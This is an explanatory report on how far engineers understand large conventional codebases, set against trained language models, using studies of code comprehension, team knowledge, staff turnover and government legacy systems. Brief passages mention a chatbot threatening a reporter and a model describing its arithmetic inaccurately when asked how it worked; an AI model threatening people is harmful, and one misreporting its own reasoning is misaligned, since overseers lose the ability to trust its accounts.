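# How well engineers understand large conventional software systems

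## What is the contrast between software and trained networks, and what counts as understanding?

Conventional software, such as web browsers, payroll systems and the programs that route telephone calls, consists of instructions that people write in a programming language and a computer carries out. An automatic procedure produces the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody chooses those numbers one by one. Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that engineers understand ordinary software because they designed it, and do not understand AI systems because they did not. The claim about AI gets most of the attention, but software researchers were gathering evidence on the claim about ordinary software long before there were chatbots.

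### Source code, binaries and weights

A food delivery app can serve as the everyday program. Some part of it works out the driver's tip, and in simplified form that part might look like this:

```
tip = order_total * tip_percent / 100    # all amounts in cents
if tip > 10000: tip = 10000              # never more than $100
```

This is source code, the form in which people write and read a program, with meaningful names and with comments (the remarks after the # sign) that have no effect on what the computer does. The app's codebase is all of its source code. A processor cannot execute source code directly, so another program, the compiler, translates it into machine instructions. The result, called a binary, is what runs on the phone. In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software is so hard to produce, Fred Brooks (1986) wrote that the programmer thinks in operations, data types and sequences,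 while the machine program uses bits, registers and branches. Compilation removes the comments and most of the names. The app also relies on software that its makers did not write. To move the money, it calls a payment company's system through an interface (or API), the documented set of operations through which other programs use a piece of software.

A neural network has no counterpart to those two lines. A language model turns words into lists of numbers and passes them through a great many simple units that add, multiply, apply a threshold and pass on the result. The last list holds a score for each word that could come next. Numbers called weights determine how strongly one unit affects another. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its scores with the word that actually followed, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would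 have made that word more likely. After enough repetitions, the network can carry on a conversation. Further training then favors answers that people rate highly or that solve set problems.

People write ordinary source code to train a network and to run it afterwards, but they do not write its weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces, and do not need to.

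### Grown and built

*Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, by Sean Trott, observes that people tend to assume anything humans have made is ultimately comprehensible. The contrast with software explains to them why AI breaks that expectation. Its best-known wording comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Olah with the remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei gives the example of an app that lets a customer tip the driver, which it does because a human specifically programmed that feature. But when a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei compares the developer to a gardener, who chooses the species, water, light and trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape or easily explain it afterwards.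 Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, made a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that one can water and weed a tomato plant without any idea of how it works.

Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said in the podcast *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025) that an engineer wrote every line of a normal program, so anyone who wonders why it did something can step through the lines and see which ran. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses more on repair. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that the makers of traditional software can trace a fault to a line, or to an interaction they had not understood, and can then usually fix it. When a chatbot threatens a reporter, no line of code sets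 "threaten reporters" to true.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky titled the second chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's site, they grant that AIs are code running on computers but distinguish them from "traditional handcrafted software". Their example of handcrafted software is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the same site, they maintain that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing any of those numbers would do. Deep Blue is a favorable case for such understanding, because one company built it for a single purpose.

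They contrast it with a demonstration from late 2024 by the research lab Transluce. A small language model had answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers examined the most active positions inside the model and found several that were usually associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks or Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those positions, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work, then said the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

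These writers make different claims, some easier to defend than others. The boldest appears in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which says Microsoft Word "does precisely what it's engineered to do". If that means that a computer executes its instructions, the claim is true but of little use, since a network also performs exactly the arithmetic specified by its weights. (Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about levels: the laws of physics fully account for a car's differential, but a person who asks how a differential works is not asking about quantum fields.) If the claim means that Word does what its makers intended, it is false of Word and of any other program with a bug.

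The two lines of the tipping app are enough to show this. Suppose a customer uses a $20 voucher on a $15 order, and nothing elsewhere in the app stops the total from falling below zero. The order total is now minus 500 cents, a 20 percent tip on it is minus 100 cents, and the driver loses a dollar. No human specifically programmed that in. Amodei's sentence, taken literally, excludes such a case, but Soares's covers it because he allows for interactions that the programmers had not understood. Batson's point still holds, because anyone who thinks to look for the negative tip can find it by reading the lines.

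### What people know and what they could find out

In 2023, W. B. Langdon directly challenged the claim that engineers understand large conventional software systems. Matt Welsh had written that January in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society for computing, that nobody actually understands how large AI models work. In an exchange with Welsh in the magazine's letters pages, Langdon objected that this is already normal, because no person or team understands an existing large computer system. Staff leave, he wrote, the original team may no longer exist, and the people who now maintain the system do not fully understand it. He added that such systems can exceed a billion lines of code, yet the whole world uses them every day and profits from them.

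Welsh granted that modern software is incredibly complex, but argued that people can still inspect its source code and understand it, by hand or with automated analysis tools, unless it is written in a language meant to be unreadable. He called a large AI model "just a bunch of floating point numbers" and said that looking at them directly is as hopeless as trying to work out how a brain operates by viewing its connections under an electron microscope.

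Langdon and Welsh can both be right, because their disagreement is largely over the word "understand". Langdon uses it for what anybody knows at a given moment, and Welsh for what somebody could find out by looking. It may well be that no employee of the delivery company could describe the whole app, but any programmer there who wondered about the limit on tips could search the codebase for it and read the line within minutes.

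Neither claim is as strong as it sounds. Langdon's letter gives staff turnover and size as reasons, but no measurements. Welsh moves rather quickly from the fact that people can read any part of a program to the idea that they can understand the whole. Reading a billion lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 95 years. Brooks had already observed that the elements of a program interact, so the complexity of the whole grows much faster than its size.

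Welsh's verdict on AI models is somewhat dated. Interpretability research, which uses a trained network's weights and internal activity to explain what it computes, can now recover some mechanisms. In OpenAI work from November 2025, researchers trained small language models in which most weights were zero, then looked for the parts responsible for simple tasks. One task was to close a string of Python text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They isolated a handful of connections that detect the type of the opening mark and copy it to the end. These connections still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the connections. People can therefore work out what a network's numbers do, at least when the network is small and trained to be readable. Commercial models take much more work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts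 of a large language model* (2025) reports that a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort to analyze, and that the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

### Brooks on growing software

The word "grow" has an older use in software engineering, which can mislead readers who meet it there. In 1986, Brooks recommended growing software rather than building it. He recalled the jolt he had felt in 1958 when a friend spoke of building a program, while everyone else spoke of writing one. He thought the building metaphor had served well but had outlived its usefulness, because programs had become too complicated to specify accurately in advance and too complex to build without faults. He pointed to living things, especially the brain, as proof of what growth can achieve.

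Brooks took his method of growing software from Harlan Mills. Programmers first get a skeleton of the system to run, though it only calls a set of dummy subprograms. Then they replace the dummies one at a time with working code, so they have a running system at every stage. Brooks found that his student teams could grow much more complex programs in four months than they could build. He said the method requires top-down design, and people still decide on and write each added function. In the delivery app, the tip calculation might start as a dummy that always returns zero, until a programmer replaces it with two lines of working code. The blog essay *Growing Software* contrasts this well with sheep farming, where farmers could pick the woolliest animals to breed but had no say in how wool comes about.

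Brooks therefore weakens the idea that conventional software follows from a complete plan someone had in mind before the work began, but he gives no support to the idea that programs and networks are created in the same way.

### Five tests of understanding

"Understanding a program" covers several abilities, and a person may have one without the others. This report tests for five of them, using a division devised for this comparison. None of the writers above divides understanding this way, although most of the tests include something that at least one of them asks for.

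Prediction means saying in advance what a program will do with new input. Batson's first reason for wanting to look inside a model is that people would like to know where it will work, where it will fail and what it will do in a new situation, without having to try everything. For the tipping app, the oversized voucher is such a situation. A less extreme one is a 15 percent tip on a $24.50 order, which comes to 367.5 cents. What happens to the half cent depends on how the programming language handles division, which the two lines don't specify.

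A driver who expected a $4 tip and received $3.60 wants an explanation of something that has already happened. An engineer might find that the app calculated the 15 percent tip on the discounted price of $24 instead of the menu price. Batson distinguishes an explanation that only makes sense to the listener from one that is mechanistically correct, and the driver needs the second kind. Anthropic's researchers found their model giving the first kind. It had added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When they asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. A programmer who describes the tip calculation from memory can make the same mistake, but somebody can check the description against the code.

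Understanding software also includes being able to change one thing without disturbing another. Raising the limit on tips to $200 means changing the figure in three places, two in the code and one in the comment. If a fraud check in another part of the app treats every tip of exactly $100 as suspicious, the edit silently disables that check. Brooks counted this among the permanent difficulties of software, because complex structure makes it hard to add functions without side effects. Engineers can be much better at explaining software than at changing it safely. The Year 2000 problem arose because programmers had stored years as two digits, which was easier, so 2000 looked like 1900. Everyone knew the cause, but by Soares's account the repair still took a lot of effort.

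Explaining why a part exists is different from explaining what it does. The comment in the second line records that a tip never exceeds $100, but not why. A customer may once have typed 500 for 5.00, or the payment company may refuse larger sums. An engineer who doesn't know the reason can predict what the limit will do to any tip, but not whether it is safe to remove. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that builders know the reason for each part, reasoning that Deep Blue's engineers would not have put a gear into the machine without knowing what it did.

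The most demanding test of understanding is to establish that a program will never do a certain thing. Amodei's worry about AI is mainly that developers cannot rule out harmful behavior in a model. They learn that a particular trick defeats its safeguards only when somebody finds the trick. With ordinary programs, too, trying many cases shows only that nothing went wrong in those cases, and Brooks thought it difficult even to list all the states a program can be in, much less understand them. A mathematical proof can cover every case, but it establishes only that the program meets its specification, a separate statement of what the program is supposed to do. Brooks considered arriving at a complete and consistent specification the hardest part of the whole task. It is easy to show that the two lines above never produce a tip over $100, whatever number goes in. It is harder to show that the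 app will never charge a customer twice for the same tip, because that also depends on the payment company's software and on what happens when a phone loses its signal halfway through and sends the request again.

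## Does anyone understand the whole of a large codebase?

Langdon claimed that no person or team understands an existing large computer system, but he offered no measurements. Others have since measured the size of such systems, and researchers have watched and questioned the programmers who work on them.

### How long it would take to read one

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on web servers, supercomputers and Android phones. Its source code is public. A blogger writing as sk ran four counting tools on the version in preparation on June 30, 2026, and reported the results in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. The files totaled 43.2 million lines, or about 32.4 million without comments, blank lines and files that hold no source code.

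Some companies have more. Uber keeps the programs it has written in the language Go in a single collection of 97.2 million lines, according to *DR.FIX* (2025), a paper on repairing bugs automatically. About 6,000 programmers work in that collection and make about 1,500 revisions a day, or roughly one a minute. Rachel Potvin, an engineering manager at Google, put its codebase at about two billion lines in The Next Web's *Google’s codebase spans 2 billion lines* (2015). Google's article *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* describes the growth up to then as exponential, so the codebase is probably much larger now.

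Most codebases are much smaller. In *CIDR* (2026), a catalog of 4,225 code collections from industry, the median collection has 14,157 lines, and only 7.6 percent have more than 500,000.

A person who read one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 5,760 lines a day and 1.44 million a year.

| Codebase | Date | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median industrial codebase | 2026 | 14,157 | 2½ days |
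| Linux kernel, code only | June 2026 | 32.4 million | 22½ years |
| Uber's Go code | 2025 | 97.2 million | 67½ years |
| Google | 2015 | about 2 billion | about 1,400 years |

Five seconds a line is an assumption, and it is too slow for a list of constants and much too fast for difficult code. Even at one second a line, reading the kernel would take four and a half years.

The reader would also never catch up, because the kernel grows faster than they could read it. According to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, the kernel grows by an average of 400,000 lines per version, and a new version comes out about every two months. If a quarter of the new lines are comments and blanks, as in the kernel overall, developers add 300,000 lines of code in the time the reader takes to read 240,000.

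Nobody needs to read all of it. The kernel's largest driver, which operates AMD graphics chips, has about 6.35 million lines, some of them generated automatically, and a computer without such a chip never runs them. The reading times show only that nobody has understood these codebases by reading them from beginning to end.

### Time spent on understanding

Programmers spend much of their time trying to understand code. *Measuring program comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) recorded 78 professionals on seven projects at two outsourcing companies in China, following each for two weeks, for a total of 3,148 working hours. A program logged what the developers did with keyboard and mouse in their programming tools, web browsers and document editors. The researchers sorted the time into comprehension, navigation, editing and everything else. Comprehension took about 58 percent. This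 included reading, which the researchers inferred from signs such as a drifting mouse pointer, and pausing a program to inspect it. Clicking and searching counted as navigation, so the figure would be higher if comprehension included them.

An earlier study by Minelli and colleagues arrived at 70 percent, from 18 developers over 700 working hours. But Xia and colleagues point out that only seven of the 18 were professionals, and that three doctoral students supplied more than 85 percent of the data. The study also covered only what people did inside their programming tool. *AI-Guided Exploration of Large-Scale Codebases* (2025) gives the same figure for professional developers in general, without mentioning any of these limits. In a controlled experiment with ten participants, Ko and colleagues got 35 percent. The share evidently depends on who takes part and what the researchers count, and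 Xia's 58 percent probably best describes professionals at work.

Roehm and colleagues watched 28 developers work for 45 minutes each while the developers explained aloud what they were doing. They found that developers commonly avoid understanding a program when they can get by without it, and would rather ask someone face to face than read the documentation. Maalej and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 1,477 people about which kinds of knowledge matter and how programmers share them. People may well behave differently with a researcher sitting beside them, as Xia's group notes, and a survey records only what people say they do.

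The percentage of working time spent on comprehension measures effort, not how much engineers understood by the end of the day. It does suggest that the people who work on a codebase every day do not carry most of the answers in their heads, since they would otherwise have little reason to keep looking. In Xia's data, senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones did. They may have already known the code, read faster, or settled for understanding less, and a log of mouse movements cannot show which explanation is right.

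A test of understanding would be better evidence, but researchers have not settled what such a test should measure. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, notes that they have never agreed on a definition of code comprehension, and that few studies have compared the common measures, most of which found no correlation between them. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, warns that participants may use a shortcut to finish the task without understanding the code.

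Experiments also tend to use very small programs. In the mid-1980s, Littman and colleagues asked programmers to modify a "complete system", a personnel database of 250 lines. Programmers who systematically traced how its parts worked together did better at the modification than those who read only what they thought they needed. At five seconds a line, the program takes 21 minutes to read. Nobody can trace the whole Linux kernel that way, so everyone who works on it has to read only what they think they need.

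### Detailed in one place, coarse elsewhere

For *Understanding Large-Scale Software* (2019), Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers for about an hour each to find out what it means to understand a system of that size. Almost all of them distinguished at least two levels of understanding. Black-box understanding of a component means knowing what it does, what goes in and what comes out. White-box understanding also includes how the component does it. In the delivery app, someone who works on receipts only has to know that the tip calculation takes an order total and a percentage and returns an amount in cents, but someone who wants to change the limit on tips has to know its two lines of code.

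People who work on a large system know the inside of the part they are working on, treat the neighboring parts as black boxes, and have a rough picture of how the main parts pass data to one another. Their mental models, or internal pictures of how the system works, are detailed in one place and sparse elsewhere. One interviewee described diagrams in which his team's entire module appears as a single line. He said the team worries a lot about what happens inside that line, but it may not interest someone describing the larger system.

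A rough picture of a system is useful in itself. For the interviewees, understanding a system meant knowing its structure, how data flows through it and why it was designed that way, and one of them said it did not require knowing how to program. A rough picture can also help engineers decide which parts to study in detail. Levy and Feitelson cite a case study by Aniket Kulkarni, who had to understand a 500,000-line system to reuse it. He eventually found about 25,000 lines that were critical to understanding the rest. At the speed assumed above, reading those lines would take less than a week, compared with four months for the whole system.

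Much of the ignorance is deliberate. The interviewees repeatedly mentioned wanting *not* to understand, and Levy and Feitelson note that programmers divide software into components partly so that others don't have to know the details. If many people use a component, a programmer may trust it without looking inside. Some also rely on unit tests, short programs that check whether each piece of code still gives the expected results. A programmer can change code they only partly understand, run the tests and move on if nothing fails. One interviewee called this "automation of understanding", though others said it was not a recommended method.

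*Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems* (Levy and Feitelson, 2021), the extended version of the study, reports what share of people the interviewees thought understood the package or system they worked on well. For groups of a few people up to several dozen, the most common answer was about 20 percent, usually the architects, technical leads and other senior developers. In teams of up to four, it could be more than half. These are the impressions of 11 people from a small set of companies in one country, and nobody tested what the 20 percent knew. Even so, 20 percent is a low estimate for experienced people to give of their own colleagues.

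One of them, a well-known open-source developer, said there were parts of the code "that nobody knows very well today". People could still fix bugs in them, but nobody understood the philosophy behind the module. By the five tests, people could explain this code and make at least small changes to it, but could not give the reason for it.

### Why simple questions need research

Sean Goedecke writes in *Nobody knows how large software products work* that engineers often don't know what their product does. At large technology companies, he says, often only a handful of people can answer a question such as whether a certain type of user has access to a certain feature, or how many plans the company offers. Sometimes nobody can, and an engineer has to investigate.

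He blames features that affect every other feature. Suppose the delivery company introduces business accounts, which let employers restrict what their staff can order. Whoever adds a feature must then also decide whether employers can switch it off. A free trial raises a similar question about every feature, and so does expansion into a country with strict payment rules. Soon nobody knows whether an employee on a trial account in that country can tip the driver. The company could have avoided the problem by leaving these features out, but they bring in customers who couldn't otherwise use the product.

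The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. Thirty features that can each be on or off for a given customer form 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2). Engineers who discussed ten pairs a day would finish in about nine working weeks. But each added feature doubles the number of on/off combinations, so 30 features have 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that checked one combination a second would need 34 years to check them all.

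This overstates the difficulty, because many features don't affect each other. The language of the menu, for example, should not affect the size of a tip. If programmers could split the 30 features into two groups of 15 that never affected each other, each group would have 2^15 = 32,768 combinations, and the total would fall to 65,536. Goedecke's business accounts and trials are hard to separate this way, though, because their purpose is to affect the other features.

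Documentation helps less than one might expect because the code keeps changing. Goedecke thinks one person could document even a complicated system, given enough time, if it stopped changing. In a company that changes its code every minute, the people documenting it have to work faster than the people changing it. Programmers know this, so they use documentation with caution. One of Levy and Feitelson's interviewees said his attitude to code comments was to "respect them and suspect them".

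Engineers may also have made no decision that could be written down. Many behaviors, according to Goedecke, come from default choices that happen to interact. For example, trial customers of the delivery app might have no payment card on file, and the tipping code might skip the charge when there is no card. A trial customer who tipped would see a thank-you message, but the driver would get nothing. Nobody at the company decided this, and the person who writes the manual would be the first to discover it.

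Goedecke reports his experience as an engineer and gives no measurements, and he argues for less than his title suggests. He says that if a healthy team looks after a piece of code, at least one member can usually answer a question about it from memory. He also says the only reliable way to answer many harder questions is to look at the codebase. This supports Langdon on what people know and Welsh on what they can find out. Reading the code is not always enough, so engineers also set up test accounts to see what happens, or change bits of code and watch the result, which Goedecke calls "exploratory surgery". Any answer they find may be wrong after the next revision.

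### Can a group understand what no member does?

If no one person can understand a whole codebase, its programmers may still cover all of it between them, since each knows a part. The Linux kernel seems to work this way. More than 2,000 developers contributed to version 7.1, and they probably could not have done so if each had needed to understand the whole kernel.

The negative tip from the delivery app shows the weakness in this reply. The tips engineer knows that tips depend on the order total, and the vouchers engineer knows that the total can fall below zero. Until the two talk, nobody at the company can predict that a driver will lose money.

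So a group can hold all the information needed for a conclusion that none of its members has drawn. The reply is still a good one for explanation, because when a driver complains, the company can bring the two engineers together and explain what happened. Prediction is harder, because somebody must think of bringing the right two people together before anything has gone wrong. If a different team looks after each of the 30 features, there are 435 pairs of teams that might need to talk. To rule out a behavior altogether, the company would have to know that no combination of features produces it, and conversations about pairs would miss any behavior that requires three features at once.

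Companies have ways of directing questions to the right people. The most formal is code ownership, in which each part of the codebase has a team responsible for it. A small file in a folder can name the owners, so that both people and programs can look them up. Uber's Go code has more than 350,000 folders, and *GitFarm* (2026), a paper on the company's code storage, describes an automated service that scans such files to determine who owns what. A programmer puzzled by the limit on tips can look up the team and ask.

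In code review, a second programmer reads each change before it goes into the codebase. This spreads knowledge of the code and catches mistakes in the lines under review. But one of Levy and Feitelson's interviewees said that people sometimes consider a function in isolation during review. A reviewer who sees the limit on tips go from $100 to $200 can check that the comment changed along with the code, but has no reason to look for the fraud check that this edit disables if they have never heard of it.

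Asking a colleague is faster than either, if somebody knows whom to ask. Goedecke warns that companies often destroy this knowledge when they reorganize teams. Programmers' knowledge of how a program works and why it is built that way, which Peter Naur called the theory of the program, can also disappear when people leave.

All three methods work best when a question belongs to one part of the code, but "Why did this driver lose a dollar?" involves several. Each team finds that its own part works: the voucher code subtracted the voucher correctly, the tip code calculated the percentage correctly, and the payments code transferred the amount it received. Levy and Feitelson's interviewees described real problems of this kind. In one, a system that tracked objects fell short of its requirements because of the way it adjusted exposure to changing light, so the engineers had to fix the exposure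 rather than the tracking. In another, users noticed delays that came from the communication between the program on their side and the one on the server, rather than from either program.

Giving each team its own component can make such problems harder to see, because people who work on only one component have fewer chances to learn about the others. One interviewee described a project in which each team instead built a set of features across every component. Most of its developers had a basic understanding of the whole system, and about half could deal with complicated problems that involved all of it.

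## What happens when the people who wrote a system have left?

Langdon gave staff turnover as one reason nobody understands large systems. Programmers have disagreed since the 1980s about how much understanding of a system anyone can recover after its team has left.

### Naur's case for starting again

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' main product is the knowledge in their own heads, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

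Naur based his argument on two cases. In one, a group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler to handle a slightly larger language. They had the annotated source code, a written discussion of the design and personal advice from the original group. Even so, several of their main proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Instead, they relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The original group spotted this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

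The other case was a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance, but regularly got into difficulties that the first group could easily resolve.

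Naur concluded that programmers can do three things that a newcomer cannot learn to do from any text. They can relate each part of the program to the part of the world it deals with, explain why each part is the way it is, and see how best to fit in a change. The third requires recognizing what the new demand has in common with something the program already does, and Naur thought nobody could reduce such similarities to rules, any more than they could the similarity between two faces. Suppose the delivery company wants to let customers tip the restaurant as well. An engineer with the theory can judge whether this is another tip, which needs the same limit and fraud check, or closer to a second payment for the food.

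Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a machine's builders know what each part is for. Naur would agree, but he thought this knowledge leaves with the builders. He wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when requests for changes can't be answered intelligently. New programmers can acquire the theory by working closely with the old ones, much as people learn a musical instrument, but Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to re-establish it from documentation alone. He recommended discarding the code and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the old program, and possibly less.

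His cases don't support that recommendation. They show that good documentation failed to convey a design to capable people, but nobody in either case tried a rewrite, so they don't show whether a rewrite costs less.

### Goedecke's reply

Goedecke's *In defense of not understanding your codebase* accepts that a team which loses its theory will struggle, but calls Naur "dead wrong" about starting again. Goedecke argues that a large system with users has thousands of odd cases and quirks, and that even a team that knows it intimately could not reproduce them all from scratch. Successful rewrites first separate the old code into small chunks, then replace one chunk at a time. This requires many changes to the old system, so only a team that can change it can replace it.

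Goedecke also says that engineers revive abandoned code all the time, and that he has done it himself. They start by understanding one flow from end to end, then slowly branch out, making careful changes as they go. A new team at the delivery company might follow a single tip from the customer's tap to the driver's bank account and ignore everything else. Then it could look at what happens to the tip when the customer cancels the order.

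Part of the disagreement is about size. Goedecke can believe that rewriting one or two hundred thousand lines is relatively straightforward, particularly with existing tests to reuse. Naur's monitoring program was that size, but programs have grown since then. The compiler GCC grew from about 100,000 lines in 1987 to more than 14 million in 2015.

Naur also expects more of a theory than Goedecke does. Naur's programmer can justify every part of the program. Goedecke's has only a partial theory, and he thinks everyone who works on a sufficiently large codebase has a partly wrong one. A new team using his method can follow a tip through the app to learn what the $100 limit on tips does and where the code applies it, but not why somebody chose $100. Naur is right that this kind of knowledge is easy to lose, though engineers can do a lot without it, as Goedecke argues. However, Goedecke doesn't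 count the takeovers that failed.

### How many people would have to leave?

A project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, to put the project in serious trouble. Programmers worried about this before the term existed. In 1994, someone on the mailing list for the programming language Python posted an imaginary report that its creator, Guido van Rossum, had died, to start a discussion about whether Python would survive without him.

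Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated the number from the record of changes that programmers keep for each file. They gave each developer a score for each file, using weights from earlier experiments:

```
score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)
```

FA is 1 for the developer who created the file and 0 for anyone else, DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number other people have made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and above 75 percent of the highest score for that file. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

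The researchers applied this method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The truck factor was one in 34 percent of them and two in another 31 percent. The Linux kernel, excluding its drivers, had the highest, at 57.

The score shows who has worked on a file, which is not quite the same as who understands it. Suppose an engineer created the delivery app's tipping file, changed it five times and left, and a colleague has changed it ten times since. The formula still scores the departed engineer higher, at 4.44 against the colleague's 4.36. Developers of several projects complained about this emphasis on the first author. One pointed out that even the original author has to approach code that is old enough "with essentially fresh eyes". Someone who has read or reviewed the file many times without changing it scores nothing.

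The method also treats all files as equally important, and the choice of files can change the result greatly. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers counted its thousands of installation recipes, but 2 when they left them out. *Knowledge Islands* (2024) cites a study in which a different measure of expertise made the estimates more accurate. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) uses that version of the method to study the effect of AI-generated code.

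Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether losing the people identified would cause trouble. Among the 62 projects with usable answers, the developers agreed in 24, partly agreed in six, disagreed in 27 and gave no clear answer in five. Most of those who disagreed said others could take over.

When the people who wrote a system leave, often nobody takes over. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,932 popular projects and found that 315 had at some point lost all their main developers. Of these, 128 (41 percent) recovered, usually because one new person took over. In 41 percent of the recoveries, the new main developers had never contributed before the old ones left.

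These newcomers are evidence against a strict reading of Naur, but weaker evidence than they seem. The former developers may still have answered their questions, and the new main developers who replied to a survey most often said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them. The projects that recovered were also small, with a median of 54 files. The study doesn't show whether people tried and failed to understand the code of the 187 projects that didn't recover, or had no wish to maintain it. Some developers may also have come back later, since the researchers treated a year without changes as a departure. *Myth* (2024) describes a study of 18 projects in which a departed developer had a 35 to 55 percent chance of returning.

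### Government systems from the 1960s

Unlike an open-source project, a tax system cannot be abandoned when its maintainers leave. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to nominate the old systems they most needed to modernize. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) describes the 11 worst of the 69 nominated. These 11 are between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight use outdated programming languages.

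The oldest system, from 1964, manages contracts for the Department of Defense and has about 13,000 users. It is written in COBOL, an early language for business programs, and assembly language, which corresponds almost one-to-one with a processor's instructions. Officials told GAO that they still have the skills to maintain it, but that the average age of its developers and technical experts is above 60. New programmers are hard to find and need a long time to learn.

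In March 2000, the department announced that it would retire the system in October 2002. It missed that date because existing technology could not readily support the system's complex functions. A 2015 plan never received funding. A technical study completed in 2024 recommended translating the code automatically into a modern language, and the department is now testing tools to do so. It expects modernization to cost $60 million to $90 million and to save between $870,000 and $2.6 million a year. Even with the lowest cost and the highest savings, the work would take 23 years to pay for itself, which helps explain why other projects keep getting funded first.

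The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) processes business taxes with a 1965 system that is written in assembly language and costs $331.8 million a year to run. Programmers wrote many of its rules directly into the code, so adding features takes a lot of effort, and fewer and fewer people have the skills to do it. The IRS put the cost of modernizing the system at $549 million. An independent estimate came to $1.25 billion, though officials thought it assumed too large a project.

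The records of individual taxpayers are in another system of about the same age, the Individual Master File. According to *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, from the taxpayers' advocacy group NTU, in 2009 the IRS abandoned one attempt to move them to a new system. It later set a target of 2030 for replacing the old system, but then suspended two projects essential to that work and moved their staff elsewhere, as GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* describes. In March 2025 the IRS paused its modernization programs altogether to rethink its priorities. By then it had spent $5.7 billion from the Inflation Reduction Act on technology of all kinds, according to Brookings.

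The IRS's technical staff has also shrunk, from 8,504 in October 2024 to 7,135, according to figures from the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration cited in FedScoop's *IRS faces inventory backlog, IT project delays this filing season, watchdog says*. The figures don't show how many of those who left knew the old code.

None of these systems is dead in Naur's sense. Programmers have made significant changes to the Defense system since 2002 to keep up with new policies and regulations, so somebody still understands it well enough to change it. The agencies supplied the information themselves, and those seeking money for a replacement have a reason to stress the dangers. Budgets and priorities, rather than ignorance, also caused many of the delays. Even so, the cases count against Naur's advice. The agencies have found it hard to replace these systems while people who know them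 are still there to help, and replacing them is unlikely to get easier when those people retire.

### What comes back and what does not

Engineers who inherit a codebase usually also have its version history, which records the date and author of each change, along with a short message. They can look up who last changed any line. At the delivery company, the history might show that one engineer added the $100 limit and the fraud check for $100 tips on the same afternoon. A new team would know from this that the two belong together, which they couldn't learn from either piece of code. The message might give the reason for the change, or it might be too brief to explain it, such as "fix tips".

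A system's development history can also be lost. Avelino and colleagues excluded 677 of the 3,000 projects they considered for their 2019 study because most of each project's files had appeared in a few early batches, a sign that part of the history had been lost in a move to GitHub.

A new team can also write characterization tests, which record what the program does now. The engineers run the program on a wide range of orders, save each result, and set the tests to fail if a later change produces a different one. These tests make changes safer, but they record mistakes along with intended behavior. If the sample includes the $20 voucher on a $15 order, the tests will pass only if the driver still loses a dollar.

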